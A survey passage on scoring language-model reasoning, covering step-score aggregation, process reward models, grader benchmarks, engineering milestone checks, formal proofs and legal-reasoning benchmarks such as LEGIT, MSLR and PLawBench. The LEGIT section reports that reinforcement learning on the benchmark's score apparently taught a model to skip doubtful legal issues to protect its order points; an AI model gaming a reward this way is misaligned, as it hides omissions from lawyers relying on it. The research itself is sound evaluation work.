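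Similarity in meaning is a weak test of validity. "The deadline is 30 days" and "The deadline is 60 days" are almost identical, so they would probably score almost the same. Lee and Yu add in *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) that such measures are best at catching obvious repetition and less suited to catching a fluent step that contributes little. The scores may also fail to separate models. When Ling, Liu and colleagues applied ROSCOE to four recent small models on grade-school problems in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.81 to 0.83, although the models may have been that similar on such easy material.

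Freja and colleagues measure how much a model's probabilities for its next words shift from one step to the next, and use the pattern to predict whether the final answer is right. The method needs neither a reference nor a judge. It worked well in mathematics but gave very little signal on medical questions, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. Because the method learns to predict whether an answer is correct, it is not designed to find an unsound argument behind a correct one.

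### From step scores to one number

With T steps and a score pₜ for each, three common ways of combining the scores are

$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t \qquad \text{minimum}=\min_t\, p_t \qquad \text{product}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t$$

The table applies them to the Veterans Affairs response, and then to a padded version with five more harmless steps that each score 0.98.

| Rule | Five steps | Ten steps, after padding |
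|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Averaging the step scores hides a bad step, because a reader who sees a mean of 0.84 would think the response is good, and padding raises the mean further. Taking the minimum score reveals the bad step but leaves out all the others, so a chain with three steps at 0.40 scores the same as a chain with only one such step.

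If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that the earlier steps are valid, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole chain is valid. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that training a system to maximize the sum of its step labels favors chains with as many valid steps as possible, while training it to maximize the product favors chains with no invalid steps.

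The product also penalizes long chains, because every score below 1 lowers it. A chain of 55 steps that each score 0.98 has a product of 0.33, the same as the response with the false deadline, though none of its steps looks doubtful. Part of this penalty is justified, since a longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. But if a grader never gives more than 0.98, even to a step that is certainly true, a model lowers its score by writing out more correct steps.

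Another option is to report where the chain first fails. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and accepts the solution if no step does. In the example, this picks out step 3. The result depends on the threshold, though, and at 0.35 the response would pass.

The strictest rule is that one bad step fails the whole chain. Mishra and colleagues used it for their correctness score on civil-procedure questions. CoT-Pass@k, which requires a right answer and sound reasoning in the same attempt, also uses it. The rule suits deductions in which the conclusion needs every premise. It is too harsh when an argument offers independent grounds, as legal arguments often do. If a defendant gives two reasons to dismiss a case and one is wrong, the other may still be enough. The rule also magnifies a grader's mistakes. A grader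 that wrongly faults 2% of valid steps would fail about a third of sound 20-step chains (1 − 0.98²⁰).

### Process reward models

Instead of paying people to score every step, researchers can train a model to do it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) sets out the two main types. An outcome reward model reads a question q and a whole solution x and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it:

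$$p_t = \text{PRM}\left([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t\right)$$

Uesato and colleagues compared both kinds of training on grade-school problems in 2022. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more human feedback. Annotators marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4 on these labels to score steps, then ranked many solutions to each problem by the product of their step scores and kept the top-ranked one.

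On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method chose a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. The experiment therefore shows that step scores help to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions were sound.

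Later developers tried to do without human labels. The usual method, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes, is to stop a solution after step t, have a model finish it N times, and count the number Kₜ of these continuations that reach the right answer:

$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{K_t}{N}$$

This estimate is noisy when it is based on few continuations. If half of all possible continuations would succeed, an estimate from a sample of eight has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

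The method's main weakness is that a false step can score high if it still leads to the right answer, and collecting more continuations does not fix this. After the false step "The deadline is 30 days", nearly every continuation would conclude that an appeal on day 20 is in time, so K would be close to N and the step would score near 1. Zheng and colleagues raise this objection, noting that models often make errors on the way to a right answer, which could invalidate many of the labels. They add that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations.

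### Testing the graders

ProcessBench and PRMBench test how well a model can find faulty steps in solutions that it is given.

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from four mathematics datasets. The model under test has to name the earliest faulty step or declare the solution correct. In one problem, the task is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, so the model under test has to name that step.

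The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error (aₑ) and one on solutions without (a_c):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

A grader that approves everything has a_c = 100% and aₑ = 0%, so it scores 0. A grader with 90% on one and 50% on the other scores 64%, below the simple average of 70%.

Human annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on its label, and discarded about 30%. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge, so its scores may overstate the models' ability.

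In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led on ProcessBench with an average score of 87.9%, ahead of GPT-4o at 61.9%. Existing process reward models scored between 26.6% and 42.1%, and one that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K reached 56.5%. They suggest that general models benefit because they can reason before judging a step. These figures are two years old and are a poor guide to the limits of leading models. The findings on how to train specialized graders have changed less. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that a grader trained on automatic labels still did very badly on ProcessBench in 2026, and that the strongest grader in its comparison was trained on large-scale labels for individual steps.

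For PRMBench, Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to include errors. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, and covers nine categories in three groups:

- **Simplicity:** redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- **Soundness:** steps that contradict known facts, contradict other steps, borrow a rule from a field where it holds and apply it where it does not, or state a falsehood with great confidence.
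- **Sensitivity:** missing conditions and subtly altered statements, along with a test of whether the grader accepts different correct solutions to one problem.

The borrowed rule is closest to the legal problem of whether a law applies, as with the California housing statute cited to a tenant in British Columbia.

The average solution in the benchmark has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty, so a grader that accepts every step would be right about 84% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore build their score, PRMScore, on negative F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that the grader flags. They adjust it for graders that lean toward one verdict. The best model in early 2025, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people.

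Ling and colleagues tested newer but small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 600 PRMBench items. The models judged 70% to 82% of steps correctly, which is no better than marking every step correct would do on the full benchmark. They found the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. Telling the models the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. These percentages are not PRMScores, so they cannot be used to tell whether models now match people.

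The total score also combines different kinds of fault. The best specialized grader in early 2025 scored 72.2 on borrowed rules but only 50.4 on redundancy. Lee and Yu found that leading step graders struggle to distinguish valid but unnecessary steps from necessary ones. A redundant step wastes the reader's time but doesn't make an argument unsound. Anyone choosing a grader for legal work should therefore look at the soundness scores separately.

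### EngTrace: checking the intermediate values

Engineering problems allow a more mechanical check because a program can compute the intermediate quantities in a solution. For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts write 150 templates in five branches of engineering. Each template is a short program that picks realistic values, generates a question, and computes the answer and every intermediate value.

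In one template, a mass hangs from two springs, and the model must calculate the combined stiffness and the natural frequency. With a mass of 50 kg and springs of 2,000 and 3,000 newtons per meter side by side, the combined stiffness is 5,000 newtons per meter and the frequency is √(5,000/50) = 10 radians per second. If the springs are end to end instead, the stiffness formula changes, so a model cannot succeed by memorizing one sequence of steps.

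Three experts reviewed each branch's templates and solved one example from each template by hand before seeing the solution. The researchers mixed in four deliberately faulty templates per branch, and every expert rejected all four. A template entered the benchmark only if all three of its experts approved it.

The intermediate and final values that the question does not supply are called milestones. **Milestone Coverage** is the share of them that a response r reaches:

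$$m(r) = \frac{|\mathcal{R}(r)|}{|\mathcal{M}|}$$

Here M is the set of milestones and R(r) is the set that the response reaches. A program first looks for each milestone's value anywhere in the response, allowing for a difference of 0.5% and a change of units. A judge model then checks the values that the program could not find, which make up 11% to 24% of the total, depending on the model under test. In a problem about the viscosity of a gas, the program found one of seven milestones and the judge found two more in another form. The final answer was wrong, but the response had coverage of 3/7, or 43%.

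Another program repeats each calculation shown in the response and flags any result that does not follow from the numbers shown. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 because the correct value is 0.95263.

The October 2026 version gives results for 11 models, each of which answered 2,250 questions. The column on flagged arithmetic covers only responses with a correct final answer.

| Model | Final answers | Milestone Coverage | Correct answers with flagged arithmetic | Calculations checked per response |
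|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 89.9% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 91.2% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 91.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 89.7% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 88.4% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 88.1% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
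| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 89.2% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 81.2% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

The top five models' final-answer scores are within 2 percentage points of one another, and only three of the ten possible pairs differ by more than chance would explain. Their written solutions differ much more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost tied on final answers, but the program flagged a calculation in 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3% of Claude's.

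The highest rate, 23.2% for Qwen3-235B-2507, is partly due to how much arithmetic that model writes out. It showed about twice as many calculations per response as Claude Sonnet 5, and the two models slipped at a similar rate per calculation, roughly 2.5% to 3%. The flags are reliable, since 171 of the 189 on which an expert reached a decision were real slips. But these are arithmetic slips that left the final answer right, which is a much milder fault than a wrong principle.

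Outcome scoring gives wrong answers zero, but they often contained a good deal of correct work. Those from the four lowest-scoring models stated 46% to 59% of the milestones, compared with at most 17.5% that would match by coincidence.

Under coverage, a valid alternative route loses credit. One question gives the velocity of a fluid at every point and asks for its vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at x = 1.3. The reference solution computes two rates of change, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. One response simplified the formula to 3x and went straight to 3.9. Its reasoning and answer are correct, but it stated only one of three milestones, so its coverage is 1/3. The judge model correctly marked the other two values as unnecessary for this route. Gull and colleagues give no credit for that ruling, because in a test the judge also excused a quarter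 of the values that a response had simply failed to state.

The opposite error, passing faulty reasoning, is more serious for anyone who wants to measure soundness. In one test, researchers altered a sound solution to say that the hydraulic radius of a channel is its wetted perimeter divided by its area, which inverts the formula, but left the correct calculation in place. Every number matched, so the response passed. The researchers put 60 misstated rules or formulas like this into solutions with correct answers, and the programs caught none. Four judge models, each shown the altered step, caught at most about a third.

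The checks also missed natural errors. Fifteen experts marked every step in 300 responses from five other models. In the responses with correct answers, the arithmetic program and a judge model together found only 36% of the steps that the experts had marked as faulty. For the best of three process reward models, about three in four flags in those responses were false alarms. A response without flags may therefore still be unsound, and high coverage shows only that it reached the expected values. Similarly, a legal rubric can check that a response mentions each issue without checking its analysis of them.

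### Proofs that a computer checks

Outcome and process scoring give the same result for a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean. Every step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails, so an accepted proof is a valid derivation of the theorem. Because the check needs no reference solution, a valid proof passes even if its approach is unexpected.

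A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

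Scores like those from process reward models would be useless for a proof of 17 million lines. If each line were a step and a grader were 99.9999% sure of every one, the product of those probabilities would be about 1 in 24 million. A formal checker avoids this problem because it establishes that each step is valid instead of estimating how likely that is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and that the proof does not assume extra axioms.

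That human part of the work is most of the difficulty in a legal argument. Statutes use ordinary words whose limits courts have to settle, such as the "moral obligation" that can defeat a claim under Article 985 of China's Civil Code. The facts are findings from evidence, and the parties may dispute them. A mathematical proof also stays valid when more theorems are added, but a legal argument that looked complete can fail once another provision is considered. For example, the 30-day deadline does not apply if a federal agency is a party.

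Programmers could write the appeal rules in a formal language and have a computer check the argument about day 20. The checker would confirm that the appeal is in time whether the premise was the 60-day rule or the 30-day rule. It could reject the 30-day rule, which is the wrong one here, only if the formal rules also stated when each deadline applies and someone had correctly entered that the opponent was a federal agency.

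## Scoring legal reasoning by the issues it covers and decides

A grader who checks every sentence of a legal argument can find false steps but may miss an omission, because no sentence contains the error. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Korean insurance case. The insured person had died with a rice cake in the mouth, and the beneficiaries sued the insurer for 54 million won. To win, they had to prove that the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Paramedics had noted signs of choking, but the post-mortem report gave the cause as undetermined, and a witness said that the deceased had fainted several times after drinking. The court accepted that the death was sudden and fortuitous but dismissed the claim because the evidence did not establish choking.

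Suppose a model writes that the plaintiffs are the beneficiaries, that they have to prove the policy covers the death, that they have not done so, and that the court will therefore dismiss the claim. Every statement is true and the outcome is right, but the response leaves out the issue that decided the case, which was whether the death had an external cause.

To detect such an omission, a grader needs a list of the issues that a good answer should address. An issue here is a question that the parties dispute and the court has to answer. If the list has N issues, and the response addresses C of them and decides K of those as the court did, then

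$$\text{issue coverage}=\frac{C}{N}\qquad\qquad \text{issue correctness}=\frac{K}{N}$$

### LEGIT: judgments as trees of issues

Lee and colleagues built the LEGIT benchmark from 24,406 judgments of Korean district courts, of which 300 form the test set. All are civil or administrative cases in which the law fixes the outcome. The researchers removed cases that depend on a judge's discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering, because a well-reasoned prediction could still miss the amount the court awarded.

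Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each judgment into a statement of facts and a tree of issues. The claim and the court's order are at the top of the tree. Each issue below pairs the parties' arguments with the court's conclusion, and may branch into narrower issues that it depends on. In the insurance case, the claim for 54 million won leads to the question of whether the insurer has to pay. That depends on whether the death was sudden and fortuitous, and whether the cause was choking, which would make it an external accident.

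The median case has seven issues. The researchers corrected the test cases by hand but left the training cases as they were. Lee and colleagues checked 50 training cases and judged 46 fully answerable from the extracted facts, three partly answerable and one unanswerable.

The model under test sees the facts and the claim, sets out its reasoning and predicts the order. A judge model then checks each issue separately, and the response gets a score out of 10:

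$$\text{LEGIT score}=5\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{order correct}\}+2\,\frac{C}{N}+3\,\frac{K}{N}$$

Here are two responses to a case with five issues:

| | Order | Issues covered | Issues decided correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | Right | 3 | 1 | 5 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 6.8 |
| Response B | Wrong | 5 | 4 | 0 + 2.0 + 2.4 = 4.4 |

Response B contains much better analysis but scores lower, because the formula gives at least 5 points for a right order and at most 5 for a wrong one. The points for reasoning therefore only affect the ranking of responses that give the same order.

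Lee and colleagues give the order the most weight because predicting it is the task's basic goal. They give correctness more weight than coverage because deciding an issue takes more precise reasoning than noticing it. These weights are reasonable for a test of predicting court decisions, but a lawyer preparing a case would probably prefer Response B, which identifies every issue and gets only one wrong. B leads by 4.4 to 1.8 out of 5 on the reasoning points alone, so it makes sense to report the three components separately.

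The formula also gives every issue the same weight. One sample response to the insurance case finds that the plaintiffs have not proved choking, and dismisses the claim without asking whether the death was sudden. It covers two of the three issues and decides both correctly, so it earns 8.33. (The paper prints 8.67, which does not follow from its formula.) Yet the argument is legally complete, because the plaintiffs had to prove every condition and failing on one was enough to lose. A response that found in their favor would have had to cover all the conditions. A fixed list of issues cannot reflect that the number an argument needs to address depends on its conclusion.

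Issue correctness also scores outcomes, but issue by issue. The judge model compares the response's conclusion on each issue with the court's but does not grade the reasons. Where the court simply accepted or rejected each argument, a response that named every issue and guessed each conclusion would average 3.5 of the 5 reasoning points.

LEGIT also does not check citations. Lee and colleagues left them out because different precedents often support the same rule. They found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers attached to one rule about debtors who transfer property to avoid paying. Leaving out citations avoids the false misses that probably affected the counts from Taiwan's bar exam, but it also means a response can earn full marks while citing the wrong law.

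### Whether graders agree on the issues

Seven Korean lawyers marked responses to 44 of the test problems, which contained 300 issues. They worked in two groups that could not confer. They were told to be lenient on coverage, accepting any argument legally equivalent to the one in the judgment, but strict on conclusions, which had to match the court's on details such as the sum owed and the date from which interest ran.

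The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The two groups of lawyers reached 0.87 on the LEGIT score. Agreement between the lawyers and judge models from the GPT and Gemini families ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. The lowest value, for GPT-4.1, is below the commonly recommended minimum of 0.67.

The lawyers' 0.87 is partly due to half of the points depending on the order, which is fairly easy to check. Graders who agree on the order give similar totals. Agreement was lower when the graders had to label each issue as not covered, covered but wrong, or covered and right. The average F1 across these labels was 71% between the two groups of lawyers and 62% between lawyers and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge models tended to be too generous because they treated related legal concepts as equivalent.

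Judge models agreed more with one another when they checked issues one at a time. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also had them read the whole judgment and give each response a single mark from 0 to 10. Alpha between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.26 for the single mark, compared with 0.82 for the LEGIT score. Most pairs of capable models agreed more on the LEGIT score, though GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed slightly less.

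### Right conclusions without the right sub-issues

Of the 12 models tested, GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 5.71 out of 10, and the lowest score was 4.02. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The tree structure also let the researchers measure how often a model decides an issue correctly after omitting or misjudging the narrower issues beneath it. The table gives the share of covered issues that each model decided as the court did.

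| Narrower issues | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 12B | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None covered | 58% | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| At least one covered but decided wrongly | 34% | 26% | 29% | 21% |
| All those covered decided correctly | 92% | 94% | 91% | 88% |

When GPT-4.1 decided a narrower issue wrongly, it still reached the court's conclusion on the broader issue about a third of the time. Some of these conclusions are correct but rest on unsound reasoning. In other cases, the mistake may be harmless because another ground is enough to support the conclusion.

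Lee and colleagues also found that responses with higher reasoning scores more often predicted the right order, and they suggest that better reasoning causes better predictions. Case difficulty could explain at least part of this link, since models are more likely to get both the issues and the order wrong in hard cases.

### How retrieval and training changed the scores

Lee and colleagues tried to improve Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with retrieval and with reinforcement learning. For retrieval, a program searched a collection of statutes and precedents and placed ten results before the question. They compared a keyword search with a search by meaning, and also tried supplying all the authorities the court had cited. For reinforcement learning, they used the LEGIT score as the reward. The last column of the table is calculated from the average coverage and correctness scores.

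| Version | Order (of 5) | Coverage (of 2) | Correctness (of 3) | Total | Covered issues decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.82 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.02 | 56% |
| Keyword search | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 4.42 | 61% |
| Search by meaning | 2.07 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 4.40 | 62% |
| Court's own citations | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 4.63 | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.81 | 70% |

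Retrieval improved all three components, and the court's own citations improved coverage the most. The ordinary searches also helped, even though they seldom found the right law. Keyword search retrieved only about 4% of the authorities the court had cited, but it raised the total by 0.4 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that seeing legal text prompts the model to reason more like a lawyer. The improvement is therefore not good evidence that the model found and applied the governing rule.

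Reinforcement learning produced the highest total score, almost entirely by improving the predicted orders. The trained model covered fewer issues than before, 54%, down from 60%, but decided more of them correctly.

Coverage may have dropped because discussing a doubtful issue can make the model less likely to predict the right order, which is worth 5 points. Mentioning an issue can only add points directly, but it adds few. In a case with seven issues, covering one more earns 2/7 of a point, or 0.29, even if the model decides it wrongly. If discussing the issue lowers the chance of predicting the right order by more than about 6 percentage points, the model loses more on average than it gains. Lee and colleagues likewise think that the model learned to avoid uncertain issues because mistakes on them spread to the broader conclusions. This is worse for a lawyer, who can correct a wrong answer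 on a doubtful issue but may never notice an issue that the model left out.

The researchers also trained the same model with a reward only for the right order. In this comparison, it reached a total of 4.31, while the model trained on the full LEGIT score reached 4.77 and predicted more orders correctly. This suggests that rewarding the reasoning can improve final answers too, though the researchers ran each kind of training only once.

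### MSLR: matching an expert's analysis

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more detailed list for a single subject, insider trading in China. Its benchmark, MSLR, contains 1,389 official decisions. Legal experts designed a template based on IRAC, and people and language models together used it to divide each decision into about 43 fields, including how the inside information arose, how the accused learned of it, what they traded, how much they gained, which provisions applied and what the penalty was.

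The main score, IRAC Recall, is the average share of these fields that a model's own analysis matches:

$$\text{IRAC Recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i}{R_i}$$

Here N is the number of cases, Rᵢ is the number of fields in the expert analysis of case i, and Oᵢ is the number of those fields that the model matches. If the expert analysis of a case has 40 fields and the model matches 26, recall for that case is 65%. Dates and amounts must match exactly. A description matches if a program rates its similarity in meaning to the expert's at 0.6 or more, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

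DeepSeek-R1 separately graded the logic of each response as A, B or C, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. The table shows both scores as percentages for five of the 19 models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that told the models to follow the experts' order of analysis.

| Model | Recall | Logic | Recall, prescribed order | Logic, prescribed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.5 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 55.5 |
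| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7 | 93.7 | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.4 | 35.8 | 44.2 | 44.3 |

The two scores correlate across models but can differ greatly for an individual model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same recall with the ordinary prompt, but their logic scores were 26 points apart. Yu and colleagues conclude that a response can look coherent without following the path of a real legal decision. DeepSeek-R1 graded its own responses here, but its grades matched those of legal experts on 88% of 380 responses sampled from all the models.

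Low recall is also ambiguous, because many fields record facts, and a model can probably match some of them by repeating the case description. That may be why even a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 43%. The date of a purchase counts as much as whether the buyer knew the inside information. False statements elsewhere in the response don't lower the score. IRAC Recall therefore measures coverage, and a response with high recall may still be unsound.

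Prescribing the order of analysis helped GPT-4o but hurt the two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Legal experts who read the outputs found misapplied provisions and invented content. Yu and colleagues think the prescribed steps interfered with the models' own way of reasoning. The models did better when the prompt told them to plan their own analysis first. A benchmark that imposes one order of analysis may therefore underestimate how well a model can reason.

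### JurisBench: four stages of a judgment

In LEGIT and MSLR, the model writes one response and the grader looks for the issues or fields in it. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work of a Chinese civil judge into four stages. Its main test uses 1,000 traffic accident disputes.

1. **Cause of action:** the model reads the plaintiff's account and names the legal category of the claim.
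2. **Disputed points:** it reads the defendant's reply and identifies what the parties disagree about.
3. **Rationale:** it selects the relevant facts, laws and individual articles, and writes the grounds for a decision.
4. **Result:** it calculates each item of compensation, decides each request and names the court that would hear an appeal.

Together the stages yield nine scores. In one version of the test, the model receives the correct answers to all earlier stages, so a mistake at one stage does not affect the next. On the 394 simplest cases, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored from 0.54 on choosing the articles to 0.98 on the cause of action. Choosing the articles was the weakest task for nearly every model, and Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.05 on it.

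Gemini's nine scores average 0.77. Chen and colleagues multiply them to get 0.079, which they call a joint success rate. Several of the scores are not success rates, so the product is not the probability that the model handles a case correctly. For example, a rationale that scores 0.92 for similarity to the court's does not have a 92% chance of being right. As with step scores, the product also shrinks as more scores are multiplied.

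In the other version, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Instruct had to continue from their own earlier answers, and a score of zero at any stage ended the case. Gemini most often failed first at identifying the disputed points (51% of its first failures), and Qwen3 at selecting the facts (37%). This is a strong reason to test early whether a model identifies the disputed points, because a model that misunderstands what the parties disagree about is unlikely to reason correctly in later stages.

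The rule about zeros has strange effects, though. Gemini scored lowest on choosing the articles, but that task produced only 1.6% of its first failures, because most cases had already failed by then and citing just one of several correct articles is enough to avoid a zero. Naming the appeal court produced 14% of Gemini's first failures and 23% of Qwen3's. An error there would matter to a party who wants to appeal, but it does not make the decision about the accident unsound.

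### Three more definitions of good reasoning

LEGIT, MSLR and JurisBench compare responses with official decisions, whereas *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses model answers written by law professors. It draws on 340 exams from the University of Zurich, with 2,841 open questions. Three judge models check whether each response follows the same legal structure as the model answer and penalize errors such as invented or incorrect citations. The response receives the lowest of the three marks, which limits the effect of a lenient judge but also means that a single judge can lower the mark by failing to recognize a valid alternative argument.

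GPT-5 had the highest score on these questions, 70.2 out of 100. To test the grading, three legal experts marked 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their marks correlated at 0.70 and differed by almost 2 points on average, so experts can disagree considerably about an answer's overall quality even when they grade it against the same model answer.

LEXam also shows that multiple-choice questions can test coverage without anyone reading the reasoning. In one set of 385 questions, the model has to judge five legal statements, and each option is a combination of verdicts. A model that is sure of one or two statements may be able to eliminate the wrong combinations when there are only four options, but it has to get every statement right when all 32 combinations are listed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the same statements fell from 69% with four options to 36% with 32. Blind guessing explains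 only part of this fall, since correcting for it with the earlier formula still leaves a drop from 58% to 34%.

For *PLawBench*, legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each of 850 questions about Chinese legal practice, with about 12,500 criteria in total. In its 750 case analyses, the rubric covers the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes. Reasoning carries the most weight, and a response earns those points only if its steps follow a correct logical sequence. The final score is the number of points earned, sᵢ, divided by the number available, mᵢ:

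$$\text{scoring rate}=\frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average on the case analyses. It earned 84% of the points for facts and 70% for conclusions, but only 65% for reasoning and 54% for statutes. Other models showed a similar pattern, so scoring conclusions alone would have overstated the quality of most models' full analyses.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, use general criteria that apply to any case, and their judge model has no reference answer. They score three qualities separately:

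- **Style** measures how closely the wording resembles that of real Chinese judgments, for example in its legal vocabulary and sentence length.
- **Element** covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision.
- **Chain** covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning steps, and whether they repeat one another.

General criteria take much less work than a rubric for every case, and they can be used on new questions that no expert has answered. But the judge has to know which issues matter. An unsound argument can also have excellent style. Even the Chain score can hide a serious fault, because it is the average of four marks. A response with full marks for order, completeness and concision would score 0.75 even if it got zero for correctness.

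Cai and colleagues tested the Chain criteria by using them to pick the best of five responses to each of 1,000 Chinese tort cases. The selected responses scored 47.8 on a separate test of legal reasoning, compared with an average of 45.4 for the five models. Responses picked by a general-purpose reward model scored higher, at 50.2. Those picked by a reward model trained on preferences derived from the Chain criteria scored 50.5, so the criteria seem more useful for training a grader than for grading directly.

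They also compared training on outcomes with training on Chain scores. The model's overall reasoning score was 56.0 before training, 55.3 after training with outcome rewards and 56.4 after training with the Chain reward model. Outcome training raised the score for the final judgment by 1.6 points but lowered the score for statutes by 1.5. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome rewards don't account for how a model reaches its conclusion. The differences are small, but they are in the same direction as those in Lee and colleagues' comparison of rewards.

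### Adding up points or requiring every criterion

A response in PLawBench shows how much the scoring rule matters. A couple divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home and keep their public rental housing. They kept living together and later disputed how to share lottery winnings. The response correctly concludes that each owns half and that a separate payment of 250,000 yuan does not reduce either share. However, it omits the reason for the divorce. It argues that a receipt is invalid because of fraud without considering whether there was a serious misunderstanding. It also cites the article that presumes shared ownership, but not the one on dividing shared property.

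A judge model without the rubric gave this response 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, it earned all 10 points for the conclusion, 10 of 20 for the facts, 24 of 30 for the analysis and 5 of 20 for the statutes. The same marks give very different results under different rules:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Grade only the conclusion | 100% |
| Add up the points | 49/80 = 61% |
| Multiply the four shares (1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25) | 10% |
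| Fail the response if any of the four parts scores zero | Pass |
| Require full marks on every criterion | Fail |

Adding up points gives credit for partial work, which helps distinguish a nearly complete analysis from a poor one. But a high score on one part can offset a fatal weakness in another. If the response had earned full marks for its conclusion, facts and analysis but cited no law, it would have scored 60 out of 80, or 75%. That is higher than its actual score, even though a lawyer could not file an argument without legal authority.

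Requiring a response to meet every criterion prevents this kind of compensation. This is the right rule when each criterion is essential, as when a plaintiff has to prove every condition of an insurance claim, but it is too strict when the rubric also includes background details. A response that omitted only the couple's reason for divorcing would fail just like one that applied the wrong law throughout. The pass rate also falls as the rubric gets longer, which may help explain the low pass rate on Harvey's tasks.

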